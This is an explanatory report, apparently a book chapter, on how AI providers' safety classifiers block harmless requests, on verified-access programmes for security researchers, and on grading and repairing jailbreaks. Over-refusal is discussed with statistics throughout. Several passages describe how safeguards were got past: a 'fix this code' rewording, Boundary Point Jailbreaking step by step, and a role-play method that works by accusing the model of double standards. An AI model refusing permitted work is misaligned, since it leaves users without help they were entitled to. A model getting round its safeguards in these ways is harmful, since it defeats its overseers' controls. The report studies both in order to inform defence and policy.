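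A wider margin blocks more harmless requests, and getting any of them through then counts as a jailbreak. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, makes this point in *GPT-5.6: The System Card* (2026). If a classifier is accurate enough to allow a defensive request, nobody has to trick the model into answering it. He argues that telling harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately is the only real fix for the kind of jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension.

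After Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws, Anthropic's immediate fix was a new classifier that stopped their technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, so the fix probably prevented little harm by itself, despite the disruption to programmers.

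### Sessions, requests and professions

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. It said in the same announcement that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back to Opus 4.8. Both can be true because the first figure covers sessions on all topics, while the second covers only requests about those two subjects.

Because a session can contain many requests, fallbacks in 5% of sessions can mean that the classifiers flagged a much smaller share of requests. That share would be about 0.26% if every session had 20 requests, each equally and independently likely to be flagged. In practice, flags are concentrated in a few subjects, so they are not independent. The conversation also stays on the weaker model, Opus, after a fallback, so Opus may have written more than 0.26% of the answers.

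An average over all users can also hide a high fallback rate in a small group. If biologists ran 2% of sessions and all of theirs fell back, 95% of all sessions could still have no fallback.

The day after the launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the service switched to the weaker model. Fable 5 was answering the question normally by the time the article appeared. Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% is the share of sessions with a fallback, so it doesn't show how many answers each user loses to mistakes like this. Someone planning a week's meals might get one answer in ten from the weaker model, while a biochemist who asks about proteins all day could get nearly all of them from it.

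Independent testers got very different figures depending on what they asked. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collected several of them:

| What the testers counted | Share Fable 5 refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---:|
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | about 8% |
| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

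Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. Counting blocks as failures lowered the overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. The classifiers must therefore have blocked more than a third of the GPQA Diamond questions, which is not apparent from the overall index.

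### The August biology update

On August 6, 2026, Anthropic introduced a new biology classifier for Fable 5. Researchers had rewritten the rules behind it to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples.

Anthropic reported that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products in testing. People asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork should now see far fewer fallbacks, and doctors can get more help with clinical tasks. Requests that Anthropic considers dual use, including professional virology, toxicology and molecular design, still went to Opus 5.

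If those professional requests still fell back as often after the update, they made up at most 15% of the biology fallbacks before it. The great majority must have come from questions that Anthropic was willing to allow once it could recognise them.

Anthropic later described the figure differently. *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September 2026, reports that the classifier fires 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. That would reduce all biology fallbacks by 85% only if elementary questions had caused nearly all of them. The September wording is more useful to a virologist because it doesn't suggest any improvement for professional research.

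Anthropic could have reduced fallbacks just by raising the threshold, but this would probably not have produced the same pattern. A small unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5 around the time of its launch. These are some of the results:

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---:|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
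| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. With only 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the classifier treated school questions as safer. If school questions scored as high as virology questions, raising the threshold would have let both through. Anthropic had to change how the classifier ranked the questions in order to allow the school ones and keep blocking professional virology, and its rewritten rules seem to have done this.

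That is a real gain in precision, and according to Anthropic, harmful content is still blocked. The company's illustration of the update shows the boundary moving through the safety margin and stopping short of dual-use requests. It is harder to tell how well the boundary held there, because Anthropic published no recall figure from before or after the update. It said only that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

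The 85% fall in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. Suppose the old classifier flagged 10,000 requests, including 800 of 1,000 harmful ones, so its precision was 8%. The new one flags 1,500. If it still catches 800 harmful requests, precision rises to 53%. If it catches only 600, precision still rises to 40%, even though 200 more harmful requests get through. The number of flags falls by 85% in both cases.

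To find out whether the new classifier protects as well as the old one, Anthropic would have to compare how both perform against attackers who adapt. Recall on plainly worded requests wouldn't show this either, because the old classifier's wide margin gave some protection against disguised requests. A narrower margin gives less, unless the new classifier is also better at recognising disguises.

A provider can also reduce flags by changing what it allows. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported around 60% fewer interventions per session from its cybersecurity safeguards in Claude Code. Part of the reduction came from allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities, which the company had previously restricted. Some of the interventions that no longer happen would have been correct under the old rule, so the 60% doesn't measure how much the classifier improved.

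### Who paid for the early release

Anthropic used the broad block to launch Fable 5 sooner, putting the classifiers' robustness and coverage ahead of their precision, according to the model's system card. In August, the company said that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the launch by "weeks or months". The better biology classifier arrived 58 days after the launch, although the model was suspended for almost three weeks of that time. Without the broad block, programmers and lawyers might have had to wait for improvements to a classifier they would rarely have triggered.

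Biologists lost less from the early release of Fable 5 than one might expect from the block rates. When Fable 5 blocked a request, Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered it instead. Biologists would have been using Opus 4.8 anyway if Anthropic had delayed Fable 5.

But a block could also waste the time a user had spent preparing a request. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a program that measures gene activity from RNA data, and wanted to rewrite it in another programming language. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) recounts that he spent time writing a detailed plan with instructions for implementation and testing. Fable 5 flagged the request at once and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8, which he could have used from the start. He was asking for help with software, though his description of the program presumably contained a good deal of biology.

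Other users had harmless sessions stop in the middle of a task, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. According to the unsigned exam test, one blocked request could also halt an entire job shared by several agents. At the rates measured in that test, a long life sciences project would probably have hit a block.

These users could be blocked however well they behaved, because the classifier reacted to their subject. Anthropic expected this and said so openly, which at least let people choose another model. It also had a commercial interest in releasing Fable 5 early, so its judgment that the trade-off was worthwhile wasn't neutral. Its strongest defence is that it narrowed the block within two months. If it had left the launch settings in place, the argument about saving time would have weakened every week.

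Anthropic's advice that professional biologists not use Fable for their research still applied to Fable 5.2 in December 2026. Better rules may unblock some of this work, but they can't unblock all of it. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and a vaccine researcher and an attacker could ask for help with that in exactly the same words. A classifier that reads only those words gives both requests the same score, so any threshold blocks both or allows both. To treat the two requests differently, the provider needs to know who is asking.

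## Security researchers and verified access

Providers need to know who is asking even more often in cybersecurity than in vaccine research, because defenders routinely look for weak points and attack them. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks using the same techniques as criminals. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of an ambiguous request. It may come from the code's owner trying to fix the flaws or from an intruder with a copy trying to exploit them.

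Proof that a security tester has permission is usually outside the conversation, in a contract or in the ownership of a server. A tester could paste the contract into the prompt, but an intruder could paste in a fake one.

Answers that help defenders are also hard to separate from answers that help attackers. Defenders often write exploits (code that uses a flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't) to find out which flaws are serious enough to fix first. Attackers can study a published fix to learn where the flaw was.

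### One code review in four categories

After Claude Fable 5 returned from its suspension, Anthropic published four categories of cybersecurity work that it uses to train its classifiers. The table gives one of Anthropic's examples for each category and shows where a request to check code for flaws would fall.

| Category | Example | Checking code for flaws | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
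|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Analysing logs | Fixing a flaw someone has already identified | Allow |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Finding a flaw that other widely available models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing | Finding a flaw that those models can't find, or writing an exploit | Block until it can limit access to trusted users |
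| Prohibited | Ransomware | Building the exploit into malware that spreads by itself | Block |

The categories depend on whether a technique is more useful to attackers or defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software, which may be necessary to test a company's defences realistically. It still prohibits them because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

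Anthropic's classifiers don't always apply these categories as intended. Taking malware apart to see how it works counts as benign, for example, but in October Anthropic still told customers that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis.

### Flaws that other models could find

Anthropic meant Fable 5 to block vulnerability finding only when it was "high-uplift", meaning that only Fable could find the flaw. In that case, an answer could give an attacker something new. When many widely available models can find a flaw, attackers can use one of those, so a refusal from Fable mainly hurts the person trying to fix the code.

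This rule is hard to apply. Suppose a user submits 5,000 lines of code that contain a simple password mistake and a subtle memory error. Other models can find the mistake but not the error, so "check this code" falls into two categories, and the classifier has no way to detect this until someone has found both flaws. The correct classification also changes whenever another company releases a better model. Anthropic added a safety margin, so Fable 5 also blocked many searches for flaws that other models could have found.

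Anthropic soon adopted a simpler rule, starting with Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. All users could look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but Anthropic still blocked searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form that users run. The same rule applied to Fable 5.1 in September.

A classifier can usually detect whether a conversation involves source code or a binary, without needing information about what other models can do. Anthropic reasons that attackers are more likely to have only the binary. This distinction is a rough guide to intent, because criminals can also read open-source code, and a hospital checking a supplier's program may have only the binary.

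Anthropic's tests suggest that the old rule would have had little left to block. On a set of open-source programs, Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, identified a flaw in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5 in 79.4%. The models differed much more in exploiting the flaws, with Mythos 5.1 achieving the highest grade of exploit on 17 targets and Opus 5 on four.

### What Fable 5 blocked

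Anthropic expected to block some legitimate security work when it launched Fable 5. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product management, said the company was being deliberately conservative, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported that security experts had mixed reactions, with some worried that the guardrails might be too weak.

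In an account in The Atlantic, quoted by Willison (2026), the security researcher Katie Moussouris described a report in which IT experts gave Fable 5 deliberately insecure code. The model refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code", and the experts then completed some further steps by hand. Moussouris considered this normal defensive use. If rewording the request is enough to get the same work done, the block inconveniences honest users and does little to stop malicious ones.

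Providers other than Anthropic also drew complaints. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, but gave no figure.

The security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 coding tasks that involved fixing vulnerabilities, and the model attempted every one. If the true refusal rate on such tasks were 1.5%, the chance of seeing no refusals in 200 would be only about 5% (0.985^200). But Anthropic always meant to allow fixing flaws, so the result doesn't contradict researchers whose requests to find or exploit flaws failed. It fits Moussouris's account, in which "fix" worked and "review" didn't.

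Anthropic measured refusals on a wider range of defensive work. It sampled security-related sessions from two older Opus models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. However, the language model classified the sessions under Anthropic's own policy. If a researcher writes an exploit to test a fix and this is high-risk under the policy, blocking it doesn't count as a mistake.

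By the autumn, researchers who review and repair source code had less reason to complain. Anthropic expected Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported, but Opus 5 still blocked penetration testing and exploit writing. For that work, users need verified access, a programme that loosens some safeguards for people whose identity and purpose the provider has checked.

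### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. By June, it offered more precise safeguards on GPT-5.5 for verified defenders and a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers that replaced these access levels in August.

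Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards around a general-purpose model such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The model can still refuse because its refusal training is unchanged. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with extra training in security work.

OpenAI compared them on requests for advanced techniques, such as combining several exploits, getting around a login or gaining extra privileges on a machine:

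| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

One request was for a tool that bypasses the password store on a Mac and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. Either a thief or someone testing a company's laptops might need this, and the request included no reason. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied and the other three refused.

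Removing the outer safeguards raised Sol's completion rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the remaining refusals came from the model itself. Blue may help much more with the work OpenAI designed it for, such as code review and malware analysis, which this test didn't measure.

The test also measured whether models would comply rather than how well they performed. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on the ExploitGym benchmark. But Sol with Blue access did better on the harder ExploitBench under its standard limit of 300 turns, and scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws. For many tasks, the main benefit of Red is probably that the model will do them. That can still be valuable. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could have combined, and reported them to Google.

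An individual who wants Daybreak must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect the account with a physical security key. A company applies through an administrator and describes its security work. After approval, the administrator turns access on for particular people or projects. Daybreak is off by default in Codex, so users must switch it on before making a request. They may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and can't pass access on to customers.

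Approval doesn't reduce refusals on every model. Under OpenAI's terms at the end of November 2026, Blue users got fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol kept their standard safeguards unless the user had Red, which individuals can't apply for. An independent researcher who wants fewer refusals therefore has to use an older model. Even organisations with Red need separate approval for the specialised GPT-6 Cyber.

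### Applying to Anthropic's programme

Anthropic's programme had a single level of access until October 2026, when it introduced three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these terms as of early December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work it allows | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
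| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All three tiers include Mythos models, so approved users get the abilities of Fable with fewer cybersecurity blocks.

Suppose a freelance researcher wants to confirm a suspected flaw for a bug bounty. She applies for Defense Access from the paid account she'll use, shows a passport or other photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. She describes her work and accepts the terms. If Anthropic approves her, the looser safeguards take effect automatically.

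A company's internal attack team must provide more evidence. To get Red Team Access, it must name its leader, document the company's security programme, and confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. It must also provide professional certificates, published work or an edited test report, and the company must attest to background checks and to controls on its devices and network traffic. An outside testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw.

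No tier permits extortion, mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline, or physical damage. Anthropic also blocks any request in which the user states malicious intent. Its biology safeguards remain unchanged. Approved users may still be mistakenly refused help with work their tier allows.

Both companies mostly check who the applicant is and what kind of work they do. A fully certified penetration tester can still attack a system without permission. Anthropic can ask the tester's employer to promise that it authorises each test, but the model cannot directly confirm that a particular test was authorised.

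### Glasswing and tools that hide the model

Anthropic announced its most selective programme, Project Glasswing, on April 7, 2026, before it released Fable. The programme gave Claude Mythos Preview to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair such flaws before attackers had comparable models.

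Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing in June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. In October, Anthropic announced that existing members would move to Specialized Access.

Another approach avoids giving people direct access to the model. Business customers using Claude Security choose a codebase for Mythos to scan and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they can't ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer because a malicious user has little opportunity to steer the model. An attacker who submitted someone else's code could still use the list of flaws, but would have to write the exploits some other way.

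OpenAI also lets approved partners put its specialised models into security products. These products can help small companies that have no security team to put through verification, but they are less useful to researchers who need to try unusual ideas.

### Applicants who can't get in

Verified-access programmes can reject the people they are supposed to admit. In the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company described passing the identity check but failing the application. Anthropic had approved him at once. OpenAI's support staff said they couldn't override the result, explain it, or offer a retry or an appeal. A colleague on the same team got in after several attempts on different devices, which suggests a technical fault.

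By November, OpenAI had admitted removing some individuals' Blue access because of an error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would get it back. It let some failed applicants try again, but support staff still couldn't change a decision. This rule prevents impostors from talking support staff into granting access, but it also leaves honest applicants with nobody to correct a mistake.

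Anthropic can approve applicants quickly, and it lets those it rejects reapply after seven days. One applicant, who writes the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), was blocked in the morning and approved within three hours. He thought applicants did best if they had public work to show, such as published research or credited discoveries. A skilled beginner would have less of this.

Independent researchers can get only limited access, whatever their record, because neither company lets individuals apply for its exploit-writing tier. Defense Access does cover confirming a flaw, which may be enough for many bug bounties. A small firm can get Red Team Access without an accreditation if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work, but someone who works alone can't meet those requirements.

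In June, Box's blog post *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* called Anthropic's definition of a defender too narrow because it left out business security teams and open-source maintainers. Both groups can now apply for Defense Access, which addresses much of that complaint. Large organisations still had a head start. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 early participants, eight of them banks or investment firms. OpenAI also gave smaller security companies credits for its models.

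Access also depends on an applicant's location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* terms listed an organisation's legal environment and the risk of it being forced to hand over access as possible reasons for refusal. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access.

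These rules allow some foreigners access. The European Union's cybersecurity agency and NATO reportedly received it through Glasswing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But a researcher in an excluded country may be protecting the same software as an approved researcher elsewhere, and flaws in widely used programs affect both countries.

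### Stolen accounts and stored data

A verified account is more useful to a criminal than an ordinary one, because the criminal might not need a jailbreak for work that the account's tier allows. If thieves took over one account in a thousand each year, a programme with 10,000 would lose about ten.

The companies therefore rely heavily on account security. OpenAI's physical keys stop someone who has stolen only a password. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use an account, at least every seven days. From December 15, it will no longer accept long-lived keys for that tier. The limits on the number of users in the higher tiers leave fewer accounts to steal. These measures do less against an approved employee who misuses the model, so both companies also monitor use and can withdraw access.

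Monitoring reduces participants' privacy. Anthropic normally requires them to let it retain their data, and penetration testers handle some of a company's most sensitive information, including unrepaired flaws. When Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, SC Media quoted a warning that regulated organisations needed to check exactly what Anthropic kept. Individual applicants must also provide identity documents.

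Without stored conversations, though, Anthropic would find it harder to notice a verified user assembling an attack over several weeks. It exempts some organisations and plans to let others keep the data in cloud storage they control. Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak doesn't change a customer's existing data retention arrangement. An individual researcher has less power than a bank to negotiate special terms.

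### Attackers who don't apply

Criminals can avoid all these checks by downloading an open-weight model, while defenders who follow the rules may have to wait for approval. One of the attackers in Cisco Talos's logs switched to a model without safeguards when another model refused his request.

OpenAI accepted part of this argument when it started Trusted Access. It expected many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon, and it wanted defenders to get its own models first. Glasswing is based on similar reasoning. A temporary lead can be useful if defenders use it to fix flaws.

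Restricting a model gives more protection when the model adds more to the tools attackers already have. Anthropic has largely accepted that blocking the search for flaws in source code isn't worth the harm to defenders. The choice of model can still matter a great deal for writing exploits. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote a complete exploit in 245 of 250 trials and Opus 5 in 131. Neither is an open model, so the test doesn't show how far open models lag behind, but an attacker limited to a weaker model could lose a substantial advantage.

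That advantage shrinks as open models improve, while lack of access hinders defenders at least as much as before. In early December, Anthropic was taking longer than its two-week target to review applications for Red Team Access because so many organisations had applied.

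## Reporting, grading and repairing a jailbreak

Providers learn of new jailbreaks from their own staff, hired red teams, bug bounties, and strangers who post screenshots online. Somebody then has to judge how serious the jailbreak is and change the service to block it. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and Claude Fable 5 was offline for almost three weeks.

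### From a report to a repair

Suppose a researcher reports that a chat model will write attack code if the user presents the request as a scene in a play. The provider's staff first try to reproduce this. A model's answers to the same prompt can vary, so a single attempt is weak evidence. If the prompt works 30% of the time and an engineer tries it five times, there is about a 17% chance that every attempt fails (0.7^5) and the engineer wrongly dismisses the report. The staff also need to know which model the researcher used and in which product, because the same model can have different filters in different products.

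Next they judge the severity. The fix for a jailbreak that produces a textbook explanation can wait for the next planned update. A jailbreak that produces working exploits for many targets may justify a crude emergency block, even if the block stops many legitimate requests until a more precise fix is ready.

A provider can fix a jailbreak by training the model or a separate classifier that acts as a filter. Training the model to refuse the reported prompt may also change how it answers other requests, while a classifier can be replaced without changing the model. Either system might learn only the wording of the reported prompt if trained on that prompt alone, so Anthropic has a model write many variations on a reported jailbreak and trains on those.

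Before releasing the repair, the provider should test it on the reported prompt, on variations left out of the training, on older jailbreaks and on ordinary requests. Older jailbreaks matter because training on new examples can weaken what a system learned from earlier ones. These tests need many attempts. A jailbreak that still works 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row (0.99^300), so the provider needs roughly 300 failures in a row to be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. After the release, staff watch for variants in real traffic and repeat the process for each new one.

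### Why a repaired jailbreak can return

A repair to ordinary software can be exact. If a program crashes when someone enters a name of more than 100 characters, a programmer can add a length check that stops longer names from reaching the faulty code. A classifier can't be repaired this exactly, because it has learned from examples where to draw the boundary between allowed and blocked text. New examples move that boundary mainly around prompts that resemble them, so a prompt that uses the same trick in a different form may still get through. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) explains that better data can sharpen such a boundary, but parts of the boundary will remain exploitable.

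In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method that finds these weak places from the outside. Normally, an attacker whose prompts all fail can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. AISI's method creates near misses by adding random distortions to a batch of harmful prompts until some get through. Suppose 40 of 100 distorted prompts pass. The attacker puts a piece of text in front of all 100, and if 45 now pass, keeps that text and tries to improve it. As the text improves, the attacker removes the distortions step by step, until the plain prompts get through too. According to CNAS, the finished text often works on prompts outside the batch.

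An attacker can run the same search again after a repair, because the search doesn't require knowing how the new classifier works. But it produces many blocked prompts, and a provider that reviews accounts may notice them.

Unlike most software companies, providers can update a hosted model for everyone at once, but some repairs arrive only in newer models. Antipov (2026), in *Сыграли на чувстве справедливости*, summarises an investigation by the technology site TechCrunch into Anthropic's ban on explicit sexual content. A British researcher found he could start a role-play with a male and a female character, accuse Claude of sexist double standards when it treated them differently, and use each concession to push further. TechCrunch reproduced the method five times. Claude Opus 4.7 and later models blocked it, but Anthropic still offered Opus 4.6 to developers. On one day in August 2026,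 that model handled about 1.17 million requests through the intermediary OpenRouter alone.

Opus 4.6 also complied with all ten of TechCrunch's direct requests for explicit content, so the elaborate method was often unnecessary. Anthropic told TechCrunch that a weakness in this area doesn't imply one in more dangerous areas, which have their own safeguards.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Within days, US officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. According to CNAS, officials heard that researchers at several other companies had done the same.

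On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. ITWeb Brainstorm's *Fix this code* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available. The US government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

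The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

The administration described the method as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". According to ITWeb Brainstorm, officials feared that military intelligence services in Russia, China or elsewhere could use the models. CNAS says the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. The fear was plausible, since Anthropic itself said that Mythos 5 found and exploited flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public, so a jailbreak that removed the safeguards would have been serious.

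Anthropic replied that this jailbreak hadn't done that. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic is right, the directive didn't deny foreign attackers anything in the report, since they could get it all from models still on sale.

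That comparison doesn't show what the same technique would have got from Fable 5 on harder code, because these flaws were easy enough for all the models to find. Anthropic said the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but trying it on flaws that only Mythos could find would have been a stronger test.

### The repair and the criticism of both sides

Anthropic's repair was the new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms for programmers. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

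In *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*, Lyons (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who had criticised Fable 5's blocks, said the supposed jailbreak was the "fix this code" prompt. She also said she was the only outside expert to have read the research. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that the prompt worked because it was a defensive request, so a provider can't remove the ability behind it without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking the fixes.

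Critics thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Hundreds of executives and technical leaders signed an open letter against the directive, according to the training organisation SANS.

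A rule based on nationality was also poorly suited to a jailbreak, which an American criminal can use as easily as a foreign one. It created work for other companies too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers to consider whether they needed ways of checking users' nationality.

Anthropic can also be criticized, because it was judging its own product and its first account was incomplete. On June 12, it described a demonstration that identified a few minor, already known flaws. It did not mention the exploit code until June 30. The policy it published after Fable 5's return lists exploit development among the activities it expected the model to block. By that standard, the safeguards had failed in one case, even if the result gave attackers nothing new.

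Willison blamed the decision on months of warnings to non-technical decision-makers that models able to write cyberattacks were uniquely dangerous. He wrote that they now looked ready to ban any model that could help secure code. Anthropic had helped create the impression of unique danger when it withheld Mythos from the public.

### Four axes and five levels

Neither side could appeal to an agreed measure of severity. Anthropic has since proposed one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

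A few days earlier, CNAS had proposed four axes of its own for the US government to use. The table compares the two schemes.

| CJS axis | What raises the score | What lowers it | Closest CNAS axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output speeds up even experts | Existing tools can do the same, or an expert has to sort good output from bad | Unlocks |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability (scores 0) | Universality |
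| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | None |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret (scores 0) | Diffusion |

CNAS's remaining axis, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. It would clearly separate the two stages of AISI's work on Fable 5, which began with single questions and moved on to tasks with several steps. CNAS's scheme also covers weapons and other subjects, whereas CJS covers only hacking.

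To grade a jailbreak on the CJS scale, an assessor first scores its capability gain. If that score is zero, the grading ends there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. The assessor may not lower this level but may raise it, for example because no repair will be available soon or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another.

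On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would probably be graded CJS-0, since weaker models produced the same results. Anthropic proposed this grading rule after the dispute, and it would settle the matter in Anthropic's favour. The rule is still reasonable, because a bypass that gives attackers only what they already have does little harm.

But the score depends heavily on what counts as an existing tool. Suppose attackers can jailbreak two companies' models to write the same exploit, and no other tool can write it. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both jailbreaks score zero and neither company has to hurry to fix its model. Yet if both companies fixed their models, attackers would have no tool that could write the exploit.

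A dangerous technique scores 0 for discoverability while its finder keeps it secret, and the maximum once the finder publishes it. Because the scores are added together, publication may also raise the overall level. That reflects the real danger, but it means that a researcher who feels ignored can make a report more urgent by publishing the technique.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with three systems that security teams already use for software flaws. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it soon, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how quickly to act. The CJS scale combines severity and likelihood in one number, which is simpler, but means that a severe jailbreak almost nobody can use can score the same as a mild one that anyone can copy.

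Anthropic was still using the scale's terms in September, when it said it knew of no jailbreak of "critical severity" in Fable 5.1. A common standard would also need Anthropic's competitors to take part, and Anthropic hasn't named OpenAI as a partner.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain by imagining someone jailbreaking a model and getting it to find Log4Shell at different times. Log4Shell is a critical flaw in Log4j, software that many programs use to record their activity. The flaw became public in December 2021.

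In the 2021 version, no other tool or model can find the flaw. The model's answer gives an attacker a way into a huge number of systems whose owners don't know they are exposed, so the capability gain is high and the grading continues along the other axes. If the technique found only Log4Shell, it would score 0 for breadth. If the technique's finder also kept it confidential, it would score 0 for discoverability. The total could then look too low for such a dangerous discovery, so the assessor may raise the level. Anthropic gives a new critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

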